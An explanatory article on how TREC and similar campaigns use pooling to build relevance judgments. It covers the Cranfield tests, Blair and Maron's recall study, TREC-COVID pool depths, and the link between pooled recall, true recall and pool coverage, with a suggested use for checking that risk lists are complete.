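# Pooling: how TREC builds a gold standard from the joined outputs of many systems, and how the method carries over to risk identification

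## The problem of checking completeness without a full answer key

Pooling is a way to build a reference set of right answers when nobody has the complete list. Several systems look for answers independently, an organizer combines their outputs and removes duplicates, people judge every remaining item, and the accepted items become the standard for measuring each system. The Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992, made pooling the usual way to evaluate search engines. In 2015 the computer scientist Jochen Leidner proposed using it to judge whether a list of risks is complete.

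Such a method is needed because the work of finding errors in a list grows with the length of the list, while the work of finding omissions grows with the size of the collection searched. Suppose a historian asks an assistant to find every letter about a certain bridge in an archive of 10,000 letters, and the assistant returns 50. The historian can check that those 50 belong on the list by reading them, but has to read the other 9,950 to check that none is missing.

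### Precision and recall

Information retrieval, the field that studies search systems, has a measure for each check. Precision is the share of the retrieved items that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant items that the search retrieved. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, traces both measures to the 1950s. Write *a* for the relevant items that a search found, *b* for the irrelevant items that it also returned, and *c* for the relevant items that it missed. Then:

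precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

recall = *a* / (*a* + *c*)

Say the historian reads the 50 letters and finds that 40 concern the bridge. Precision is 40/50, or 80%. Recall depends on *c*, which the historian can't determine from the 50 letters. If the archive holds 50 bridge letters in all, the assistant missed 10 and recall is 80%. If it holds 200, the assistant missed 160 and recall is 20%.

With an oracle, a source that gives all the right answers to any question and no wrong ones, evaluators could check completeness directly. Hardly any real question comes with one, so they use a gold standard, a reference set that they treat as correct for the evaluation whether or not it is complete. If the gold standard has gaps, recall measured against it can differ from true recall, and evaluators can't detect the difference from the recall figure alone.

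In search research, the gold standard is part of a test collection. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) defines a test collection as a set of documents, a set of topics and a set of relevance judgments. A topic is a written statement of what a searcher wants to find. *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* (Voorhees) distinguishes the topic from the query, which is the form of that need that a particular system takes as input, and one topic can give rise to many queries. A relevance judgment is an assessor's decision about whether a document answers the topic. Researchers call the file of these judgments the qrels, short for query-relevance.

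### Judging everything: the Cranfield experiments

The early builders of test collections tried to find the denominator of recall, the total number of relevant documents, by having people look at every document. The best-known attempt took place at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, under its librarian, Cyril Cleverdon, who had started with a less laborious method.

Cleverdon (1991), in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, recalled an earlier comparison in which two groups each indexed some 15,000 documents and ran searches on them. When the groups met to compare results, they could not agree on which documents were relevant, and at the end of the second day they were still arguing about what the first question meant. Cleverdon therefore avoided relevance judgments in his own first large test, Cranfield 1. He had 18,000 aeronautics papers indexed under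 four rival schemes and collected 1,200 questions, each based on one known paper in the collection. A search succeeded if it found that paper, and all four schemes had success rates between roughly 74% and 82%.

A test of this kind needs no full answer key, because the experimenter knows one right answer in advance. But it does not show how many other papers would have answered the question. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago attacked the practice of basing questions on documents in the collection, and Cleverdon changed his method for the next round.

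For Cranfield 2, in the 1960s, Cleverdon considered it vital to have "a complete set of relevance decisions for every question against every document", and accepted that the collection would have to be small. He wrote to some 200 researchers who had recently published papers and asked each to state the problem behind the paper as a question, then rate how relevant the paper's references were to it. Those references became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions. They sent any document that might be relevant to the researcher who had written the question, who made the final decision. Soboroff (2010) notes in *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment* that Cleverdon held complete judgments to be more important than a large number of topics.

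Even this did not guarantee a complete set of relevant papers, because the authors judged only what the students passed on to them. If a student overlooked a relevant paper, it was never judged. *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) describes the selection of documents for judging somewhat differently, as a mixture of manual searching and a form of citation indexing, and reports much argument over how complete the result was.

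Still, someone could at least attempt complete judgment at that size. Judging every document against every topic in Cranfield 2 takes 1,400 × 279 = 390,600 decisions. For six students working for three months, that is about 21,700 decisions per person per month, or roughly one every 26 seconds in a 160-hour month.

The collection that NIST built for the eighth TREC in 1999 has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, according to Voorhees and colleagues. Judging every document against every topic would require 26,250,000 decisions, 67 times as many as at Cranfield. At the students' pace that would take about 1,200 person-months, or a century for one person, and each further topic would add two years. The work would be even slower than this, because the TREC documents are full newspaper articles and government texts, whereas the Cranfield documents consisted of titles, author names and abstracts.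 NIST's assessors judged 86,830 documents across the 50 topics, a third of one percent of the possible pairs.

Soboroff put the practical limit for judging every document in a collection at ten or twenty thousand documents. The last fully judged retrieval collection he knew of, from late 1998, had 43,000 documents and 60 topics.

### What searchers believe about their own recall

Even when nobody can read every document, an experienced searcher might be able to tell when a search has found enough. Blair and Maron (1985) tested this in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. The lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit had just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM system that searched the full text for words and combinations of words. They stipulated that they had to be able to find at least 75% of the documents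 relevant to any request.

The two principal defense attorneys wrote 51 requests. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned these into queries and sent back copies of what they found. The lawyer graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching without limit. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed more than 75% of the relevant documents had been found.

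Blair and Maron could calculate precision directly from the lawyers' grades, but for recall they had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. Relevant documents made up less than 2% of the database for most requests, so a random sample of manageable size would have caught too few of them. They instead drew random samples from the parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents, and gave these to the lawyers to grade without telling them that they were not ordinary search results. They then scaled up from the samples to estimate *c*. This estimate left out every relevant document outside the chosen parts, so it was too low if anything, and each recall figure is therefore a maximum.

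They calculated results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check the sampling and look for bias in the grading. Average precision was 79%. Average recall was 20%, although the lawyers had believed it was over 75%. Only one request had recall above 75%, at 78.7%, and the lowest recall was 2.8%.

Differences in wording account for much of the shortfall. One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for that word together with the relevant proper names. People who criticized the event in writing used the word, but those who had been involved, and might have been to blame, called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. In another case, the researchers started from the phrase "trap correction" and found that other documents called the same thing the "wire warp" or the "shunt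 correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people in a city that had tested it called it the "air truck". The researchers stopped after more than 40 hours because they had run out of time, and they had no reason to think they had found every name.

The size of the database lowered recall further, because many single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents and searchers narrowed their queries by requiring several words at once. Blair and Maron calculated the effect. If a relevant document contains one word with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, and the two are independent, a query that requires both will retrieve it with probability *pq*. The searcher must also think of each word, which adds another factor per word. With five words and a probability of 0.7 for every factor, recall is 0.7 to the tenth power, or less than 3%. Words on the same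 subject tend to occur together, so assuming independence probably exaggerates the drop, but requiring another word can never increase recall.

The lawyers did not notice that relevant documents were missing, perhaps because they mistook precision for recall. They saw only the retrieved documents, and about four in five of those were relevant. Blair and Maron checked whether precision was higher on the requests where the first set of results had satisfied the lawyer. It was, at 85.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Poor judgment of documents was not to blame, since the lawyers' grades were almost perfectly consistent when the researchers slipped them the same documents more than once. They could recognize relevant documents but had trouble thinking of ones they had never seen.

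The researchers also tested whether the paralegals were responsible for the low recall by having a lawyer redo five of the searches at the terminal. Mean recall rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, again not a significant difference. Five searches are too few to rule out a modest advantage for lawyers, but even 15.2% is far below 75%.

The 20% comes from one lawsuit and one system of the 1980s, so it is weak evidence about the recall of search engines today. The lawyers' overconfidence is easier to generalize, because search results don't show any searcher what is missing. The study took two researchers and six support staff six months and cost almost half a million dollars, yet it produced only an upper limit on the recall of one system. The researchers conceded that they might not have found even half of the relevant documents that the searches had missed.

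### The "ideal" test collection

In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones, of the Computer Laboratory in Cambridge, and Keith van Rijsbergen had already proposed a way to share such costs in a report on the need for an "ideal" test collection (the quotation marks are theirs). By then commercial services routinely searched hundreds of thousands of documents, while research collections were orders of magnitude smaller. According to Sanderson, a key reason was that researchers insisted on knowing the total number of relevant documents for each query, which limited them to collections that somebody could read through.

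Another complaint, besides size, was that researchers had typically built each collection for one comparison and then reused it for others that it did not suit. Spärck Jones had experienced the consequences herself. She ran all her early experiments on the Cranfield documents, and Robertson recounts that some of her results on grouping related terms did not hold up when she repeated the experiments on other collections.

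She and van Rijsbergen recommended one or more large collections for the whole field to share. An experienced "Builder" would set them up, and a "Curator" would maintain and distribute them. To limit the judging, assessors would look, for each topic, only at the documents retrieved by "independent searches using any available information and device". The two researchers named this technique pooling. The joined results would form a small subset of the collection containing a sufficiently representative sample of the relevant documents, a more modest aim than Cleverdon's complete set of decisions.

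The "air truck" documents help explain why searches should be independent and use different methods. A searcher who knows only the phrase "trap correction" will not find them, however long they search, but someone who starts from the name of the test city might. Joining results helps to the extent that the searches miss different things. If no searcher knows a particular name, the documents that use it stay out of the joined set.

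Combining searches had precedents, and others arrived at the idea independently. Sanderson credits the first shared test collection built by pooling to Katzer, whose INSPEC collection of 12,684 abstracts dates from around 1981. Its assessors judged the combined results of seven searches by professional intermediaries. Katzer appears not to have known of the 1975 report.

Spärck Jones and her colleagues worked out details of the design, including how pool size affects the accuracy of comparisons between systems, and estimated the project's cost. British funding for basic retrieval research in the late 1970s was too small to cover it. According to Robertson, the plan then went unused for more than a decade, until TREC adopted it with American funding.

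A list of a project's risks poses the same problem, because a reviewer can check every risk on the list but cannot count the missing ones without a complete list for comparison.

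## How TREC builds and judges a pool

TREC puts Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen's proposal into practice every year. The conference consists of tracks, each for one kind of search. Soboroff and Awad (2026) report in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* that the 2025 conference had ten tracks and 73 research groups from 23 countries.

### One cycle, step by step

A cycle begins with the topics. When NIST develops them, its assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, write the topics and later judge the results. Since 1996, the standard format has had a title, a description of about one sentence, and a narrative that explains what makes a document relevant. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a similar format: two keywords (dexamethasone and coronavirus), a question about the evidence for the drug as a treatment,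 and a narrative stating that studies of its adverse effects are also relevant.

Topic writers try out a topic before they adopt it. A topic with hardly any relevant documents can't separate good systems from bad ones, and if a topic has very many, most of them go unjudged. In the 2024 NeuCLIR track, systems searched Chinese, Persian and Russian news for topics written in English. The topic writers looked at the top 25 results in a language and revised the topic if none were relevant or more than 20 were (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*).

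NIST then releases the topics, and each group turns them into queries its system can use. For each topic, the system returns a ranked list, often of up to 1,000 documents, with the most promising first. The lists for all topics make up one run. A run is automatic if nobody intervenes between the topic and the results. Every other run is manual, whether someone adjusted a query or spent hours reading results and searching again.

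Groups usually submit more runs than NIST can judge. Each group therefore ranks its runs in the order it would like them judged, and NIST takes a certain number from the top of each group's list. This keeps a group with many submissions from dominating the pool.

NIST takes the top documents from each chosen run, down to the pool depth, and combines them into a pool. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* uses the common name for this, "pooling to depth *k*", and stresses that each topic has its own pool.

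Each document has a unique identifier, so duplicates are easy to remove. With *m* runs at depth *k*, the pool holds at least *k* documents, if all the runs return the same ones, and at most *m* × *k*, if no two runs share a document. The merged list omits system names and ranks so that neither can influence the assessor.

The assessor then judges the relevance of every document in the pool. Judgments in the original TREC collections were yes or no, while most tracks now use grades. Because assessors disagree with one another, TREC ordinarily has one person judge a whole topic to keep the standard consistent within it. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes the result as the opinion of "this particular person".

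Finally, NIST publishes the qrels file, which has one line for each judged document. The program trec_eval compares runs with this file and reports about 85 numbers for each run. Most measures count a document with no line in the qrels as not relevant.

That rule is reasonable only if the pool has caught nearly all the relevant documents. Soboroff and Awad state the premise that the top results of enough sufficiently different runs will contain the vast majority of them. A random sample small enough to judge would contain too few relevant documents, as in Blair and Maron's database. Search systems are designed to rank relevant documents first, so pooling draws from the top of their lists.

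### A pool from three systems

Suppose three systems search for the same topic and NIST pools their results to depth 4:

| Rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | d2 | d7 |
| 2 | d2 | d5 | d3 |
| 3 | d3 | d1 | d2 |
| 4 | d4 | d6 | d8 |

The three lists together have 12 entries. All three systems returned d2, A and B both returned d1, and A and C both returned d3. Removing the four repeats leaves a pool of eight documents, d1 to d8. The assessor reads each document once, without knowing how many systems returned it.

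If the assessor accepts d1, d2, d5 and d7 and rejects the rest, system B has three relevant documents among its four, a precision of 75%, while A and C have two each, or 50%. Suppose a fourth system, D, which did not contribute to the pool, returns d2, d9, d1 and d10. Nobody has judged d9 or d10, so they count as not relevant and D scores 50%. If the assessor would have accepted d9, D's score should have been 75%. The same problem affects the contributing systems further down their lists, because a relevant document that A ranked fifth would also lie outside the pool.

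Increasing the depth enlarges the pool unevenly. At depth 2 the lists have six entries and the pool has five documents: d1, d2, d3, d5 and d7. At depth 3 there are nine entries but the same five documents, since each system's third choice is among the first two of another system. The fourth rank then adds three documents at once. Organizers therefore can't set the exact size of a pool. They can only choose the number of runs and the depth, as Roberts and colleagues point out. Pools are larger for topics on which the systems disagree more. Roberts and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because disagreement suggests that the search needs to be broader.

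### From TIPSTER to the ad hoc collections

TREC grew out of TIPSTER, a text-processing program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. The first conference met in November 1992. Harman reports in *Overview of TREC-1* that about 100people from 25 groups attended, although NIST's present table lists 22 groups. Their methods were varied enough to suit pooling, ranging from automatic thesauri and term weighting to natural language processing and pattern matching. DARPA was still sponsoring TREC with NIST three years later. Harman's *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)* calls the documents that participants searched that year the "TIPSTER/TREC collection".

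The best-known pooled collections came from the ad hoc task, which ran from 1992 to 1999. "Ad hoc" means the documents stay fixed while the topics are new to the systems. The early collections contained between 500,000 and a million documents, mostly news, and participation rose from 18 groups to about 40. Hawking, Thistlewaite and Harman describe how NIST built pools in that decade by taking the top documents, for example the top 100, from each submitted list. One run from each of the 41 groups in the 1999 task would supply 4,100 entries per topic at that depth. The average pool held 1,737 documents, so the groups' lists must have overlapped a good deal.

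Overall participation in TREC peaked at 121 groups in 2011, fell to 46 in 2023 and has since risen to 73. Organizers do not directly control how many groups take part, but the quality of the pools depends on it.

The method spread through similar campaigns in other countries. *NeuCLIRBench* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2025) lists NTCIR, CLEF and FIRE, which tested systems in languages other than English. INEX, which began in 2002, used pools for searches of XML documents, where a system can return part of a document.

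Researchers now also build pools without an evaluation campaign. *MIPR* (2026), a product-search benchmark, ran ten models and pooled the top 20 products from each. This added 299,479 judgments and raised the average number of judged products per query from 42 to 127. The models differ in architecture and training data, but one team selected all of them, so the pool lacks the independence of systems chosen by separate groups.

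### What people searching by hand add

Automatic systems can miss the same relevant documents, for example because they all rely on the words of the topic. A person can read the results, find a new name or phrase and search for it. Figures from the first NTCIR workshop, held in Japan in 1998 and 1999, show how much this helps. Kuriyama, Kando and colleagues (2002), in *Pooling for a Large-Scale Test Collection*, studied a collection of 339,483 conference abstracts, first in a trial with 30 topics. They left one topic out of the analysis because it had more than 1,000 relevant documents.

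Ten groups took part in the trial, and the researchers pooled the 16 runs submitted for the main task. The organizers also had graduate students in library and information science search interactively, aiming for high recall. The final judgments combined the relevant documents found by all methods and were treated as the complete list. At depth 100, the pool of the groups' runs contained an average of 79.8% of a topic's relevant documents. The students' searches alone found 82.0%, and the two together found 94.9%.

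The students' advantage came partly from volume, since their searches produced about 54,000 documents across the 29 topics and the depth-100 pool only 18,000. But of the 1,922 relevant documents, the students also found 256 that no other method did. The organizers' own automatic searches found 68 such documents, and the depth-100 pool found 18.

Interactive searching helped most on topics with many relevant documents. The depth-100 pool contained 89.2% of the relevant documents for topics with fewer than 50 relevant documents, but only 59.7% for topics with 100 or more. This is partly because a run pooled to depth 100 can contribute at most 100 documents per topic.

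For the main workshop, with 53 topics, the organizers therefore added interactive searches on the ten topics that had more than 50 relevant documents. Pooling the top 100 documents from each of the 47 runs captured 95.6% of the known relevant documents on average. This figure is probably too high, because nobody made extra searches for the other 43 topics, so any relevant documents that all the runs missed there are absent from the total. Even so, the pool contained only 76.4% of the known relevant documents for the four topics that had 100 or more.

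### Shallower pools for larger collections

Kuriyama and colleagues also varied the depth in the trial, which shows how quickly the work increases:

| Pool depth | Documents to judge per topic | Average share of known relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71 | 43.4% |
| 30 | 199 | 61.8% |
| 100 | 620 | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | 5,207 | 97.0% |

Increasing the pool depth from 10 to 100 takes about 550 more judgments per topic and adds 36 percentage points, while increasing it from 100 to 1,000 takes nearly 4,600 more and adds 17. Combining depth 100 with the students' searches nearly matched depth 1,000, with less than half the reading.

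As collections grew from news archives to web crawls, budgets for assessors did not keep up. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper report the pool depths in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*. NIST pooled the news collections of the 1990s to depth 100. The Terabyte track, which searched a much larger collection, used depth 85 in 2004 and returned to 100 in 2005. The 2005 HARD track used depth 55 on AQUAINT, a newer news collection whose pool researchers later found to be biased. For ClueWeb, a web crawl, the depth was 20.

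Lu and colleagues found no good rule of thumb for choosing a pool depth, since the right depth depends on the number of relevant documents, the diversity of the systems and the size of the collection. It also depends on the intended measure. If a measure uses only the top 20 results, pooling every run to depth 20 ensures that all the documents it uses from the contributors' runs have been judged. There is no such guarantee for a measure that requires the total number of relevant documents. Lu and colleagues concluded that the ClueWeb judgments suit measures of the top ranks better than measures based on recall.

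The 2022 deep learning track, in which systems searched for passages, pooled runs to depth 10. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), 82 of the 100 submitted runs contributed to the pools. Assessors began with up to 100 passages per topic, giving priority to those that any pooled run had ranked highest. Other tracks have tried using earlier judgments to choose the next document to judge, instead of fixing the depth in advance.

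### TREC-COVID: depth 7, then depth 14

In the spring of 2020, the organizers of TREC-COVID had to build a collection in weeks. TREC-COVID tested searches of the scientific literature on the new coronavirus in five rounds, with more papers and topics each time. Round 1 had 51,103 papers and 30 topics, and groups had about a week to submit their runs. Voorhees, Alam and colleagues (2020) report in *TREC-COVID* that 56 teams submitted 143 runs, 100 automatic and 43 manual.

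Pooling all of these runs to depth 100 would have produced up to 429,000 entries, but the assessors could judge only about 150 to 200 documents per topic in a week. The organizers therefore took each team's top-priority run and pooled to depth 7. This gave 56 runs × 7 documents × 30 topics = 11,760 entries. Removing repeats left almost 7,000 documents, or about 60%. That share is high for TREC and means that the systems agreed rather little about the best results.

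The assessors began judging before the teams' deadline. Their first documents came from three runs that the organizers had made with Anserini, a search toolkit, and pooled to depth 40. Removing the documents already judged from the teams' pool left just over 6,000. The round 1 qrels combined both sets and contained 8,691 judgments, between 180 and 373 per topic. At the 50 articles an hour that Roberts and colleagues assumed, this is about 174 hours of work.

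Judging the papers required some medical knowledge. The assessors in this round included indexers from the National Library of Medicine and medical students who had lost their clinical placements because of the pandemic. They marked each paper as relevant, partially relevant or not relevant. They could open each paper from the list of articles to be judged, with the topic displayed above it.

Depth 7 appeared too shallow. In eight of the 30 topics, more than a third of the judged papers were at least partially relevant. In earlier TREC collections, a share that high had usually meant many more relevant documents remained to be found. For the topic on quarantine, the assessors accepted 202 of 324 papers. Voorhees and colleagues warned that further judgments could change which of two runs scored higher on many measures, and emphasized measures less affected by missing judgments.

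A test of this soon became possible, because the assessors kept working while the teams prepared for round 2. They judged the documents at ranks 8 to 14 of the same 56 runs, which added 5,770 judgments. Voorhees (2020), in *Effect on System Rankings of Extending Pools in TREC-COVID Round 1*, scored the round 1 runs on four measures, once with the original qrels and once with the extended set. She compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. If *C* is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* the number that they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside:

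tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings a tau of −1. Tau was above 0.95 for all four measures. The 143 runs form 10,153 pairs, so a tau of 0.95 means about 250 pairs, or 2.5%, swapped order. Voorhees found only minor changes, and no single run moved far.

The list of relevant papers changed much more. Voorhees's counts for the separate topics add up to 2,352 papers judged at least partially relevant at first and another 1,070 in the extension, an increase of 45%. The share of relevant papers among those judged fell from 27% in the original set to 19% in the new one, so relevant papers were becoming rarer at deeper ranks but were far from running out. A pool can be good enough to rank search engines and still miss many relevant papers. A stable ranking therefore gives little assurance to someone who needs a complete list, such as a project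 manager identifying risks.

Voorhees regarded stability under a deeper pool as the strongest evidence in favor of reusing the collection. She also noted that the assessors had now judged about 500 documents per topic, roughly 1% of the collection, which is a very large share for TREC. But the extra documents came from the same 56 runs, so this stability doesn't prove that the collection would be fair to a new kind of system. The proportion of relevant papers was also still above a third in nearly all of the eight suspect topics.

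By the end of round 5, TREC-COVID had 69,318 judgments on 50 topics. Roberts and colleagues observed that the runs grew more similar over the rounds. One reason may be that participants could use judgments from earlier rounds to improve their systems. Pools built from similar runs take less work to judge but are also less varied.

### Pools in the tracks of 2024 and 2025

Some tracks still follow the old protocol closely. In the 2025 video search track, systems returned up to 1,000 shots for each topic, and NIST pooled and judged them in the traditional way. The 2024 NeuCLIR track went back to depth 100 for the nine runs that each team ranked highest, and used depth 50 for the others. Two years earlier it had used depth 50 for most runs and 25 for baseline runs. Its assessors judged an average of 700 Chinese documents per topic, from a collection of about three million.

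Only five teams took part in NeuCLIR that year, and every team's submissions used neural models. The organizers worried that the pools would lack documents containing the query's exact words, so they added runs based on BM25, an older word-matching method, although these mostly scored worse than the teams' runs. They also dropped a topic in a given language if assessors found more than 40% of the judged documents valuable, since there were probably many more valuable documents among those not judged.

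Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and writes an answer based on what it finds, has become a popular task since 2024. TREC's 2024 RAG track tested the search stage separately on 113.5 million passages. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports 77 runs from 19 teams, pooled to depth 20. NIST's assessors judged 27 of the 301 topics entirely by hand, and language models did some or all of the judging for the others.

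The pools for those 27 topics averaged 332 passages. If all 77 runs contributed, they supplied up to 1,540 entries per topic, of which only about a fifth were distinct, compared with 60% in TREC-COVID. Part of the difference must come from how runs were selected, because runs from the same team tend to be similar and TREC-COVID pooled only one per team. The number of runs is therefore a poor measure of how many independent searches a pool contains.

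In 2025 the RAG track received 46 search runs from 12 groups. Because time was short, assessors covered only the three runs each group had ranked highest, on 22 of the 105 topics (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

Low participation can leave little to pool. The 2025 product search track asked systems to recommend complements and substitutes for a given product. NIST's assessors judged 7,634 product pairs, but all the runs came from one team. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (2026) acknowledges that this limits the pool's value for later research. In the Million LLM track, systems predicted which language models would answer a question well. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that the organizers planned to pool the top-ranked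 models' answers for assessors to label, but did not fully do so. Instead, NIST supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared the models' answers with them.

RAGTIME, the successor to NeuCLIR, asks for reports based on news in four languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers built pools from the top three documents in each search run and up to three cited documents for each sentence of each report. The organizers did not try to find every relevant document, because any report has to leave something out. Assessors recorded useful facts from the pooled documents and turned the important ones into short questions with answers, known as nuggets. They then checked which nuggets each report covered.

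Sentences are harder to pool than documents. A document has the same identifier whichever system finds it, so one judgment applies to every later run that returns it. But two systems can express the same fact in different sentences, and someone has to decide whether the sentences match. Soboroff and Awad conclude that current methods for judging generated text do not create reusable collections, because researchers can't match new answers to those assessors already judged.

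## What recall and coverage mean when measured against a pool

Recall measured against a pool is the number of relevant documents a system found, divided by the number the assessors accepted as relevant. The second number depends on how far down each system's ranking the assessors read. When they went from depth 7 to depth 14 in TREC-COVID, the number of accepted papers rose by 45%. A system that had found half of the original papers and none of the new ones would have dropped from 50% recall to 34% with no change in its results.

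### Pooled recall, true recall and pool coverage

Pooled recall is the share of the pool's accepted items that a system found. True recall is the share it found of all relevant items in the collection, including those nobody has identified. Pool coverage is the share of all relevant items that the pool contains, and it relates pooled recall to true recall.

Let *R* be the number of relevant items in the whole collection, *P* the number of accepted items in the pool, and *F* the number of those accepted items that the system found. Assume that the assessors make no mistakes. Then:

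pooled recall = *F* / *P*

pool coverage = *P* / *R*

If every relevant item that the system found is in the pool, its true recall is *F* / *R*, and:

true recall = *F* / *R* = (*F* / *P*) × (*P* / *R*) = pooled recall × pool coverage

Suppose the assessors accepted 60 items as relevant and a system found 30 of them, so its pooled recall is 50%. The evaluator doesn't know how many relevant items the whole collection holds, but if it holds 100, pool coverage is 60% and true recall is 50% × 60% = 30%.

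The formula applies to a system that contributed to the pool if evaluators score its list only down to the pool depth, because assessors have judged every document to that depth. Below it, the system may have found relevant documents that nobody judged. A system that did not contribute may have unjudged relevant documents at any rank.

Say an outsider finds the same 30 accepted items and also 20 of the 40 relevant items outside the pool. Its pooled recall is again 50%, and the formula again gives 30%, but it has found 50 of the 100 relevant items. A general formula needs one more quantity, *m*, the share of the relevant items outside the pool that the system found:

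true recall = coverage × pooled recall + (1 − coverage) × *m*

With *m* at 50%, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. The outsider's true recall could be anywhere from 30%, if it found none of the 40 missing items, to 70%, if it found them all. Pooled recall is accurate for a system that finds the missing items as readily as the accepted ones, too high for one that finds them less readily, and too low for one that finds them more readily. By definition, the contributing systems ranked the missing items low or not at all, so a system that resembles the contributors will probably do worse on those items.

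Comparisons between two contributors are safer than the recall figures themselves. In the example, contributors with pooled recall of 50% and 40% have true recall of 30% and 24%. Coverage multiplies both figures, so on a single topic it cannot change which system is ahead. It can do so when evaluators average over topics, because some pools are more complete than others:

| | Pool coverage | A, pooled recall | A, true recall | B, pooled recall | B, true recall |
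|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 90% | 40% | 36% | 70% | 63% |
| Topic 2 | 30% | 80% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
| Average | | 60% | 30% | 55% | 37.5% |

System A leads on pooled recall only because it does well on the topic where the pool missed most of the relevant items.

### Zobel's estimate for the TREC pools

In the 1990s, it was unclear whether NIST's depth-100 pools were complete enough to trust. Zobel (1998) examined the TREC results in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* and found that the measured relative performance of systems appeared to be reliable, but that TREC overestimated recall because many relevant documents had probably not been found.

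Zobel estimated how many relevant documents were missing by extrapolation. *Estimating Pool-depth on Per Query Basis* (Pal, Mitra and Maiti, 2010) describes the procedure as starting from complete judgments for every topic down to some initial depth, then projecting the likely number of relevant documents for each topic. Each additional rank adds some new relevant documents to the pool, and this number generally falls with depth. Reading past depth 100 would add little if the number has nearly reached zero by then, but if the hundredth rank still adds new relevant documents, the following ranks probably would too. A curve fitted to the decline gives a rough estimate of how many.

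The figure later researchers most often repeat from this work is not in its abstract. Pal and colleagues give it as at most 50% to 70% of the relevant documents at depth 100, which is an estimate of pool coverage. A contributing system with a pooled recall of 80% would then have a true recall between 40% and 56%. "At most" is right because projecting the same runs to greater depth can't account for relevant documents that none of those systems would ever return.

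Zobel also proposed using the projections to decide how deeply to judge each topic. Assessors could go further on topics likely to yield more relevant documents and stop early on the others. Zobel argued that this would find significantly more relevant documents than judging every topic to the same depth, for the same effort and without making the evaluation less fair.

Comparisons between systems can hold up even if a third or more of the relevant documents are missing, provided each system has retrieved about the same number of the missing ones. Judging those documents would then raise the systems' scores together and leave their order much as it was. Lecture slides from NIST report that the additional relevant documents were spread roughly uniformly across systems but very unevenly across topics. Other NIST slides credit this finding to Harman's work on TREC-4 as well as to Zobel's. Zobel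 also tested whether the pools were unfair to systems that had not contributed to them, by rescoring runs as if they had not contributed, and found little harm. Voorhees and colleagues report that the TREC-8 collection also proved reliable under a variant of this test.

In the data of Pal and colleagues, topics differ in how deep the pool must go to include every known relevant document. For one TREC-8 topic, the runs had supplied all 21 by depth 14, when the pool held 148 documents. None of the other 1,234 documents in the depth-100 pool was relevant. For a TREC-7 topic, new relevant documents kept appearing until depth 76. In most topics they stopped well before depth 100, but this only means that those runs had no more relevant documents near the top of their lists. A different kind of search can still find more, as the students at the first NTCIR workshop did, so the early stop is not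 evidence against Zobel's low estimate.

Lu and colleagues cite Zobel's paper as evidence that the pools of news collections had probably caught enough relevant documents for valid comparisons, whereas others cite it for its estimate of 50% to 70% coverage. Slides from a 2020 CLEF talk go further and describe the judgments from sufficiently deep and diverse pools as "essentially complete". That description is defensible if it means complete enough to rank systems, but as a claim about coverage it conflicts with Zobel's estimate.

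### Checking pools against a separate list

Zobel had to extrapolate because nobody had a list of relevant documents compiled independently of the pools. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues, 2024) builds such a list from Wikipedia. Its queries describe groups, such as the National Wildlife Refuges in West Virginia, and a passage is relevant if it gives evidence that something belongs to the group. A passage about Mill Creek Island counts because it places the island in West Virginia and describes it as part of the Ohio River Islands refuge.

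The researchers took the members of each group from Wikipedia's "list of" pages, then collected candidate passages from the introductions of articles that link to each member's article. The language model GPT-4 judged about 250,000 of these passages. The resulting collection, D-MERIT, has 1,196 queries and 60,333 relevant passages, an average of about 50 per query, drawn from nearly 6.5 million passages.

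To measure how much of this list a pool would contain, Rassin and colleagues ran 12 retrieval systems: five that match words or weighted terms, four that compare numerical representations of meaning, and three hybrids. For each query, they divided the number of relevant passages in the depth-10 pool by the number on the list. Coverage, the average of this fraction over the queries, was 31.7%.

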